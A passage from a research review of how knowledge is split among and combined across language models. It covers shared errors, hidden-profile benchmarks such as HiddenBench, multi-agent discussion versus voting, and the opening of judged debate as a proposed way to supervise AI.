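Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 49% of the time and make the same mistake 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more capable ones were more similar by this measure, even when they came from different developers.

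A low CAPA doesn't show that two models have knowledge to combine. In the connector example, both models assign a 50% chance to a match, so CAPA is 0. It is also 0 for two models that have no information about the order.

### Newer models

Results from 2026 vary a lot by type of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging many answers from one model cancels its random errors, but averaging across models does not remove the errors they share.

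For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But even perfect forecasters with the same information would have perfectly correlated errors, because an unlikely event would surprise them all equally. The high figure therefore suggests that the models draw on much the same information, but not necessarily that they share misconceptions.

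Newer models differ more in practical work. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks in a simulated organization and found that the correlation between two models' success rates across the tasks averaged only 0.37. But success on such tasks depends on planning and persistence as well as knowledge.

Choosing models from different families may not help much when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that rate is

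p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues used a common method to read judgments from the models' internal activity, and found a correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, that difference would lower the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. In their data, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they used another method to read the judgments. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models carries only about two votes' worth of independent information.

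### What a weaker model can add

The overlap is not complete, though, and a weaker model can contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been tuned for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%.

The gains were larger when the two models were less similar to begin with (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain), though adjusting for differences in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. Larger models trained by the supervisor got 42.2% of these right. Luck may explain some of these correct answers, but the result suggests that supervisors passed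 on knowledge the larger models lacked. The supervisor already had each answer, so this doesn't show that the two models combined separate pieces of knowledge.

### Choosing a model and combining models

How much a group of models knows can mean two things. One is coverage, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. An overseer who could always tell which model was right would reach that accuracy by choosing its answer. The other is joint knowledge, the share of questions that no model can answer alone but whose answers follow from facts that different models know. Choosing between the models can't produce these answers, because no model has them.

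Coverage is easy to measure, and it is often well above the accuracy of the best model. The first row below comes from the study of Colombian law and the others from Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*

| Test | Number of models | Best model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
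| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

The 100% partly reflects guessing, since at least one of 52 models choosing among four options will almost always pick the right answer. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

Some of the extra coverage also comes from having more attempts. In *CoworkerBench*, one run each of the two best models together solved 79.5% of the tasks, while two runs of the best model alone solved 79.9%. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) reports that sampling noise alone could produce much of the apparent benefit of choosing among lightly trained variants of a model, although stronger training on different datasets did produce real specialists.

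Even when at least one model gives the right answer, it can be hard to pick out. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian law questions, fewer than the best model got right alone. Adding a weaker model can lower the score. If one model gets 80% of questions right, another gets 70%, and only the weaker one is right on 8% of all the questions, then only the stronger one is right on 18%. Always choosing correctly between their answers would raise the score from 80% to 88%, but on more than twice as many questions, switching to the weaker model's answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

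Chen also tested four routers, programs that read a question and decide which model should answer it. On a mix of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The best router closed about 9% of that gap, which could be due to chance. A language model acting as the router sent every question to the model that was best overall, so it did no better than that model alone.

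Coverage is a poor measure of joint knowledge. If two models each hold one connector fact and guess whether the types match, at least one guess will be right 75% of the time, although neither fact alone determines the answer. If the models exchanged facts, both could be right every time. Models that exchange information can therefore do better than choosing the best model for each text, although *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) treats that choice as a limit on what any form of collaboration could achieve.

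### Problems that no model solves alone

Voting can occasionally produce the right answer to a question that two models each get wrong. If each model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45%, but that wrong answer differs between the models, pooling all the attempts makes the right answer the most common. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) found that such corrections were negligible across ten models and three sets of tasks.

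Letting models converse seems to help more. In *COMED*, Alballa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired a general model with one trained on medicine and gave them medical exam questions. Each model made four attempts at a question, and the two then exchanged summaries of their reasoning and continued. On questions where all eight attempts were wrong, the pair went on to find the right answer 14.2% of the time. But the questions were multiple-choice, so a model that gave up a wrong option could land on the right one by luck, and further attempts without the exchange might also have succeeded. The medical model also lost slightly more right answers through the exchange than it gained.

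Two larger studies report similar rates. In *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), various ways of combining three specialized models solved an average of 18.5% of the problems that none of the three solved alone. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined up to 32 models from academic labs and solved over 15% of the problems that all of them had failed individually. Giving the strongest model 32 attempts at each problem accounted for only 0.84% to 3.69%, depending on the dataset, so extra attempts can't explain most of the gain.

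The models may still have solved these problems without pooling facts. One model may have corrected another's arithmetic or suggested a better approach. Several of the methods also retrain the models or merge their weights, which can create abilities that none of the models had before. None of these studies checked which facts each model knew, so their results don't show how many of the solutions depended on joint knowledge.

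### A test with two-step questions

Questions that need two facts would allow a more direct measurement. For the question "Which company makes the connector on this pump?", one model may have learned which type of connector the pump uses, and another which company makes that type.

1. Ask each model for each fact separately, several times and without answer options, so that lucky guesses are rare.
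2. Keep the questions for which one model knows only the first fact and another knows only the second.
3. Give each model both facts in its prompt, and check that it can work out the answer.
4. Remove the supplied facts, let the models talk, and count the right answers. As a control, do the same with two copies of one model.

The share of questions kept in the second step measures how much joint knowledge of this kind the models have. The fourth step shows how much of it a conversation draws out.

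A single model may know both facts needed to answer a two-step question and fail to connect them, so a question that every model gets wrong does not show that the facts are split between models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often fail in this way. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on new facts could recall them almost perfectly one at a time, but did no better than chance on questions that required two of them. If such a model answers correctly after a conversation with another model, the other model may only have prompted it to use what it already knew.

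A simple calculation suggests how much the test might find. Suppose two models each hold 80% of the relevant facts, and whether a model holds a fact is independent of the other model and of the other facts. Each model then has 16% of all the facts to itself. For a two-step question, the chance that each model has exactly the half that the other is missing is 2 × 0.16², or about 5%. If the models overlap more, so that each has only 8% of the facts to itself, the chance falls to about 1.3%. Halving the difference between the models therefore halves the possible gain from choosing between their answers on one-fact questions, but cuts the share of two-step questions that they can answer only together to a quarter. Strongly overlapping models may have little to combine on ordinary questions, though they could have more on questions that need many specialized facts.

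No published study appears to have run this test on separately trained models. The closest work uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that add knowledge to one base model. *Position* (2025), which is critical of reusing such adapters, considers two that each store one of the facts needed for a two-step question. It argues that adding or averaging their weights doesn't generally let the model connect the facts. The evidence is mixed, since *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which merged adapters did help with questions that drew on several short documents. Merging weights is also quite different from conversation, where one model can write out its fact for the other to read.

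### Training, documents, tools and working histories

Developers can make models more different by specializing them. In *Scaling Participation*, Feng and colleagues compared groups of eight models, from eight copies of one model to eight different models. The most varied group performed 14.5% better.

Models can also differ in what they read after training. *Scaling External Knowledge Input Beyond Context Windows of LLMs via Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) divides a text too long for one model among several agents. The agents share what they find to answer questions that need more than one passage. They can all run on the same model and differ only in the documents they read. Tools can also give agents different knowledge, for example if one agent can search a customer database and another can search only delivery records.

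*Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026) describes separate access to outside sources as equivalent to training models on different data. That is a reasonable description of who knows what, but the two cases are very different for an overseer. The overseer can usually list the documents in a prompt and copy them into another model's prompt, but nobody has a list of the facts in a model's weights, and a model may recall a fact when asked one way but not another. Facts in weights also make it harder to establish a full-information baseline, the accuracy of one model given all the facts, because someone must first get the facts out of each model and write them down. The paper's experiment provides little evidence about facts that only one model knows. Three models that discussed competition mathematics improved from 73.3% to 90.0%, but each problem already contained all the facts needed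 to solve it.

Agents that share a model also come to know different things as they work. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), teams of simulated robots explored different rooms and then had to reach a decision together. In the kitchen setting, 50% to 80% of wrong decisions, depending on the model, came after a robot had found relevant evidence but never shared it. In the bedroom setting, wrong decisions usually came after no robot had found the evidence. The main cause of failure in each setting was the same for all five models tested, which suggests that it depended more on where the evidence was than on what the models had learned in training.

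## What happens when the facts are split among language models?

People in groups often keep evidence to themselves, as the simulated robots in the kitchen did. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts every member has favor a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining them with the facts that only some members have.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

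The research goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). In a simplified version from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, three people choose between candidates A and B. They all know the same three good things about B. They also all know one good thing about A, and each knows another that the other two don't. Everyone therefore sees B ahead by three to two, although A leads by four to three on all the facts. When all the members had all the facts, groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time.

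The private facts are complements in this choice, because one colleague's fact only brings A level with B, and both colleagues' facts are needed to put A ahead. A hidden profile also gives an overseer less warning than the connectors example does. Ann and Ben both say 50%, which shows that they are uncertain, but these three people would all vote for B, and a unanimous vote looks like strong evidence.

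Stasser and Titus argued that discussion tends to favor facts the members already share, although it ought to bring out the facts that only one member knows. This is partly because more people can mention a shared fact. If each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time.

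Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 studies. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), they found that groups discussed substantially more shared than private information and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups with complete information. The share of private facts that a group mentioned had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, which corresponds to about 31% of the variation in quality. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed.

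### The same test for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns hidden profiles into a benchmark of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents play village leaders who must decide where to evacuate after heavy rain.

| Who knows it | Facts |
|---|---|
| All four agents | West City is across a bridge, and its hotels are ready with supplies. East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a driveway, walking trails and a usable school with little privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. |
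| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

The water from the dam will make the bridge unsafe, and the fire cuts off the tunnel, so the villagers should take the driveway to North Hill. The private facts form two pairs that work much like the connectors. A high river isn't very worrying until someone mentions the dam, and a burning road matters only if you know where the truck was going. The agents don't know that their facts differ, and the prompt limits each message to one or two sentences.

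Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 generated tasks that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts, but at most 20% of the time with the facts split and no discussion. This selection guarantees a large gap in accuracy between these two conditions, at least for GPT-4.1. The benchmark measures how much of that gap discussion closes.

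Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups with split facts averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model with all the facts. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* that 59 of the tasks have three options and the other six have four, so random guessing would score about 33%. Before discussion, the models scored between 8% and 22% because the shared facts favor a wrong answer. Discussion helped, but it raised average accuracy only to about the level of guessing.

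Gemini-2.5-Pro did best of the models, scoring 67.1% after discussion against 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between these two scores, 75 percentage points, and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. How well a model solved the tasks alone poorly predicted how well it did in a group.

Li and colleagues also gave their three hand-written tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

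| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts from the start | Share of the gap that discussion closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a full set of facts but worse at assembling one. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4.1 was limited to two sentences at a time and the people weren't. But *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a similar difference in a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. When only one member of a group had picked a certain card, people almost always brought it up early, while groups of models often never mentioned it.

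### What gets the private facts into the open

Li and colleagues tried many ways to improve the discussions. The table shows the main results for GPT-4.1. The three tasks are the hand-written ones, and the 18 tasks are those three plus 15 picked at random.

| Change to the discussion | Tasks | Ordinary discussion | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that their information may differ | 3 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
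| Tell agents to share all their information | 3 | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Make one of the four agents a dissenter | 3 | 23.3% | 49.2% |
| Add a secretary who summarizes every round | 18 | 3.7% | 24.1% |
| Exchange facts in a fixed format, then decide | 18 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Put all of each agent's facts in its first message | 18 | 3.7% | 92.6% |

Letting the agents talk for more rounds made little difference. Accuracy on the three hand-written tasks was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, and the margins of error are wide enough that these differences may be noise. Asking the agents to be more cooperative, or to reason step by step, left accuracy between 20% and 24%.

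A dissenter's effect depended on the model. On the three tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9% without a dissenter and 30.6% with one. An overseer who added a devil's advocate as a general precaution could therefore make results much worse.

Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three (seven tasks) and by 25.0 points in groups of four (58 tasks). Li and colleagues generated five new tasks for each larger group size, and the gains were 6.4 points with five agents, 19.7 with six and 0.6 with seven. This is weak evidence that group size caused the difference, because five tasks are very few and each size had different tasks.

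Forced disclosure is the most informative of these tests because it changes only one part of the discussion: the models no longer have to decide what to share. It raised accuracy to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had scored 17.3% in ordinary discussion of the same 18 tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can combine facts once they have them, and that they fail because they don't bring those facts into the discussion.

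The exchange-then-decide procedure achieves most of this gain without requiring full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 72.7% this way and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 74.3%. The procedure suits hidden profiles especially well because the private facts are the ones that count against the leading option.

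The size of these jumps is somewhat suspect. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion of the 18 tasks but about 34% on the whole benchmark. Flash-Lite's baseline on the 18 tasks was 4.3%, but it scored 66.7% on the three hand-written tasks in the dissenter test, which alone would bring its average over the 18 to at least 11%. The discussions in the two experiments must have differed in some way, so it is safer to compare numbers only within a row. The conclusion about disclosure still holds, because 92.6% is high whatever the baseline.

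### When the facts are many

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 30 computing tasks to teams of 2 to 100 agents, each with an equal share of the data. In the easiest ten, the team combines simple results from each member, for example to find the largest number. In the middle ten, each agent mostly needs data from its neighbors, as with running totals. In the hardest ten, such as sorting, any agent may need data from any other. These are the results for pairs of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

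| Tasks | One agent with all the data | Two agents with half each | Share of performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining simple results | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% |
| Using neighbors' data | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% |
| Using everyone's data | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |

The true losses may be larger, because another summary in the same paper gives this model an average success rate of only 34.4% in pairs. Teams of 50 agents never solved the hardest tasks, although a single agent with the same data had a 26.7% success rate on them.

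The agents talked readily and often organized themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the information they need but fail to combine it. Their main evidence is a score for partly correct answers. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 88.0% on this score but only 62.0% for exact answers. They take this to mean that the agents held nearly all the necessary information.

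That inference is weak, because the score on these tasks counts agents whose answers come close to the truth, and an agent can come close while missing some of the data. For example, the largest of 90 numbers is often nearly as large as the largest of 100.

The evidence from the transcripts is more mixed. Liu and colleagues classified what went wrong in about 300 runs, some of which had several faults. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 contacted 28 others and then answered 208, when the correct answer was 114. In 30%, the agents gave conflicting answers. In 29%, agents had all the data but still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. So even here, stopping too early was more common than failing to combine a complete set of facts.

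Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. HiddenBench hides four short facts, and the answer is plain once the agents share them. Its agents fail because they don't suspect that others have different information. Silo-Bench's instructions describe the split, so agents know they need each other. But they may have to collect data from dozens of sources, notice when the set is complete and compute with it exactly. In one Silo-Bench task, the team must compute the exclusive-or of numbers held by 100 agents. This resembles the connector question on a larger scale, and a single missing number can make the answer wrong. In one run the team gave 12 different answers.

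### One model with both halves

If this explanation is right, a model should have little trouble combining two partial views when it has both, and more trouble when it has one and a partner has the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Collaboration Tax*, with 11 models on 32 puzzles. They split each puzzle into two views, neither of which was enough to solve it. A single agent got the whole puzzle in one condition, and both partial views, which it had to merge, in another. In the third, two copies of the model got one view each and talked, knowing that the other had a different view. The scores run from 0 to 1.

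| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through mazes and maps | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Questions about networks and family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Schedules and other constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent's performance fell very little when it had to merge the views itself. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appeared only when the views belonged to different agents. In Silo-Bench, the single agent always receives the data already merged, so the results can't separate difficulty with merging from difficulty with working together.

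Working together involves more than disclosing facts. Sun and colleagues had a model check each conversation for four things: whether every claim came from one of the views, whether anyone asked a specific question, whether someone wrote out the combined facts before answering, and whether the partner reworked the answer. At least two of these were missing in two thirds of the failed conversations. Not writing out the combined facts was the strongest single predictor of the loss.

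In one transcript, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended the conversation after agreeing on only the first step through a maze. Another pair shared their facts and wrote out a combined map, but one agent proposed a route through a square that its own map marked as a wall, then ended the conversation before its partner could check the route.

Splitting the facts hurts route-finding most because one wrong step ruins every step after it, whereas a wrong answer about a family tree leaves the other answers intact. This fits the idea that the loss grows with the length of the computation the agents must share. Stronger models lost less, and on the constraint puzzles two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Telling the models to cite sources, ask a question, write out the combined facts and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss,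 plus or minus 14 percentage points.

### Good messages that don't add up

Agents can fail as a group even when each says something true and useful. In *CRAFT*, a test by Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), three "directors" each saw one side of a structure made of colored blocks and sent instructions to a "builder", which saw only the current state of the board. The builder was always GPT-4o-mini, and it had a list of up to five moves that would bring the structure closer to the target, so it only had to pick one that fitted the instructions.

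Nath and colleagues had a language model grade each director's private reasoning and public message. These grades were almost the same whether or not the builder then made a correct move. The grade that did differ was for whether all the messages together were enough to identify a correct move. As with the connectors, the value of one message depended on the others.

The seven proprietary models wrote better individual messages than the eight open-weight ones but made less progress on their structures, averaging 0.387 against 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285, while the small open model Mistral-7B scored 0.631. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.675. Directors in weak teams kept asking the builder to remove blocks, even early on, when there was little to correct. Directors who put more emphasis on what only they could see tended to ask for more removals, and three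 directors could each want different blocks removed.

HiddenBench agents fail to share what only they can see, so it is striking that sharing such information was correlated with worse results in CRAFT. But the correlation rests on 15 models, and a more capable builder might have resolved the conflicts. CRAFT shows that private observations can interfere with one another if nobody reconciles them, which is a different problem from failing to share them.

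### Do newer models share more?

Imel and colleagues reran HiddenBench with two small older models and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, with its reasoning mode off. After two rounds of discussion and a vote, they gave a fresh copy of the same model either the transcript, all the facts, or only the question and its options.

| Model | Group's majority vote | Copy with the transcript | Copy with only the question | Copy with all the facts |
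|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6% | 22.1% | 33.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 33.8% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 89.7% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was much better than the older models at using all the facts, but groups of DeepSeek models were no better than groups of older models at assembling them. A copy of the model did worse after reading a group's discussion than without reading it. An overseer who reads such a transcript may therefore be worse off than one who doesn't.

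The likely reason is that the transcripts contained few of the private facts. An automatic text search found only 1.7% of them stated in full in the DeepSeek discussions. The search misses paraphrases, so the agents probably shared more, but the low accuracy suggests they still left out many. The short messages and two-round limit probably contributed.

An instruction to state concrete observations before recommending anything raised the accuracy of the Llama copy with the transcript from 30.8% to 55.9%. Asking only for a full and careful reply raised it to 38.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. Qwen didn't clearly improve with either instruction.

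More elaborate control over the exchange can improve results further. With the method in *Consilience* (2026), groups matched or beat the full-information baseline on 11 of 12 models. A group can beat that baseline because a model can overlook facts even when it has them all. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may share facts more readily.

### When every fact is on the table

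Disclosure seems to solve the problem completely on HiddenBench, partly because the benchmark's private facts always point to the right answer. Imel and colleagues showed this by giving a copy of Qwen only the private facts. It got 91.3% of the answers right, 21.5 points more than with all the facts. With only the shared facts, it got 5.6%. A model could therefore score well on HiddenBench just by trusting facts that few agents know, but this rule would fail whenever the private facts were misleading.

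Imel and colleagues built a second test, CrossProfile. In one of its 60 decisions, a hospital chooses a supplier of scanners by price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. Five of the 12 facts support the best supplier, three true but misleading facts support a rival, and four are irrelevant, such as criticism of a company's logo. The experimenters keep the wording of the facts the same but vary which kinds every agent holds and which kinds only one agent holds. Scripted agents then state every fact they have.

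One way to shorten such a discussion is to keep the rarest facts first, up to a fixed length. When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, Qwen and Llama got at least 90% of decisions right from these notes. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, they got between 18% and 40% right. Averaged over all the arrangements, the rule did no better than keeping facts at random. These results are also a reason for caution about the exchange-then-decide procedure, in which every agent is asked for an objection to the leading option, because Li and colleagues tested it only where that option was wrong.

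Complete notes didn't guarantee a good decision either. When the useful facts were private and the misleading and irrelevant ones were distributed as in an ordinary hidden profile, Qwen and Llama read all 12 facts but chose correctly only about 55% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time. Each line of the notes named the agents who had stated the fact, and the models gave extra weight to facts with several names. Removing the names raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 97.2% and the other two models' accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points.

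So a model can fail at weighing facts, as well as at sharing them or computing with them. People may have a similar problem. Imel and colleagues cite Alsobay and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model facilitator got human groups to share more information but didn't improve their decisions.

Removing the names can lower accuracy. Qwen's fell by 10.6 points when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones were private. In CrossProfile, four agents' agreement about a supplier's repair times was not real evidence, because the experimenters had given all four the same sentence. Their agreement would have been evidence if each agent had checked the times independently.

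## Does debate bring out what the debaters jointly know?

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In a group discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own for a few rounds and then vote. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Unlike participants in a discussion, who can all support the same answer, the two debaters have opposing goals, which give them a reason to look for facts against each other's answers but also to withhold some facts.

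### Discussion against a plain vote

The standard discussion procedure comes from Du and colleagues (2023). Several agents, usually copies of one model, get the same question, discuss it, and vote on an answer. Early work found that this made models better at arithmetic and reasoning, but a vote among several answers tends to beat a single answer even without discussion.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects. They gave five copies of a model seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They tried three kinds of discussion at three lengths each, and the table shows the combination with the best average accuracy.

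| Model | One copy alone | Best discussion, then a vote | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, plain voting's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five tests, the best discussion averaged 70.3% and the vote averaged 69.1%. In a smaller test with three copies of GPT-4, one round of discussion never changed the result by more than about a point.

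Some of the gains from discussion in earlier papers may come from errors in extracting the models' final answers. Discussion appeared to beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0% under the older extraction method. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored higher, by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### Why expected accuracy doesn't rise

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose the counts add up to A, and a of them are for the right answer. The agent then gives the right answer with probability p = a/A. It sees N answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the count of an answer each time it sees it. If all the agents have the same p, then on average Np of the answers are right, and the expected new probability is

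(a + Np)/(A + N) = (pA + Np)/(A + N) = p.

This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Some discussions move the agents toward the truth and others away from it, but the average change is zero.

Discussion can even make the final vote slightly less accurate, because it makes the agents' answers more alike. If five agents each start with 6 of 10 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, their majority is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 67.5% after one round.

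The measurements fit the theory only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. On common-sense questions, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.4% over five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, more than the theory would suggest.

The researchers also tried to push the discussion toward the truth. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they tried making agents favor the previous round's majority. This helped, but average accuracy was still lower than with a plain vote.

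### Does the theorem cover agents with different facts?

The theorem covers such agents only if they don't share their facts. Suppose Ann saw the order and Ben saw the delivered part. If they exchange only "match" or "no match", each is right half the time both before and after the exchange, as the theorem predicts. If Ann writes "type A was ordered", Ben can answer correctly every time. The counting rule can't represent the effect of that sentence, because under the rule an answer affects the listener in the same way whatever reasons come with it.

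The result also doesn't hold for everyone who updates beliefs correctly. Someone who starts at 50% and reads a sensor that is right 70% of the time will, on average, give the true answer a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Real evidence raises expected belief in the truth, but the agents in the model don't gain this way because the answers they hear come from the same beliefs they already hold.

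Choi and colleagues extend the theorem to agents with different beliefs. If the agents all see one another's answers and hold their beliefs equally firmly, the group's combined belief doesn't drift toward the truth either. But these agents still only count answers, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not apply to agents with different prior beliefs or reasoning abilities.

Several later papers change the assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents also state their confidence, and expected accuracy rises if they tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that examine what they read, as long as their criticism tends to favor the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale theorem with a rival theory, in which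 one response that strongly fits the truth raises the expected accuracy of the next round.

That rival theory offers less hope when the facts are split among the debaters. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that discussion gained most when the agents' first answers included right ones, which left more room for improvement, and it describes discussion as limited by the supply of proposals. In a hidden profile, nobody may propose the right answer until someone has stated the relevant fact.

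### When discussion persuades agents of the wrong answer

Discussion can also make answers worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. After two rounds of discussion, all ten groups did worse on common-sense questions when judged by majority vote, though often by less than the margin of error. On a broad test of knowledge, seven groups got worse. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group with one Llama and two Mistrals. Results were slightly better on school mathematics, where six groups improved.

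Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Giving way to a majority is often sensible when everyone has the same information, but an agent may be alone in its answer because it holds a fact the others lack. If it gives way without stating that fact, the group loses it. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would be rewarded only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce harmful changes of mind, and in many cases they became more common.

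### The proposal for judged debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate as a way to supervise AI. Two agents give answers to a question and take turns making statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can and pointing out what its opponent has missed.

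Debate is appealing because the judge doesn't need to check a whole argument. If Ann defends a proof with a thousand steps, Ben can point to the one he thinks is wrong. Ann breaks that step into smaller ones, Ben picks one of those, and they continue until they reach a step the judge can check herself. With perfect players and enough rounds, the judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

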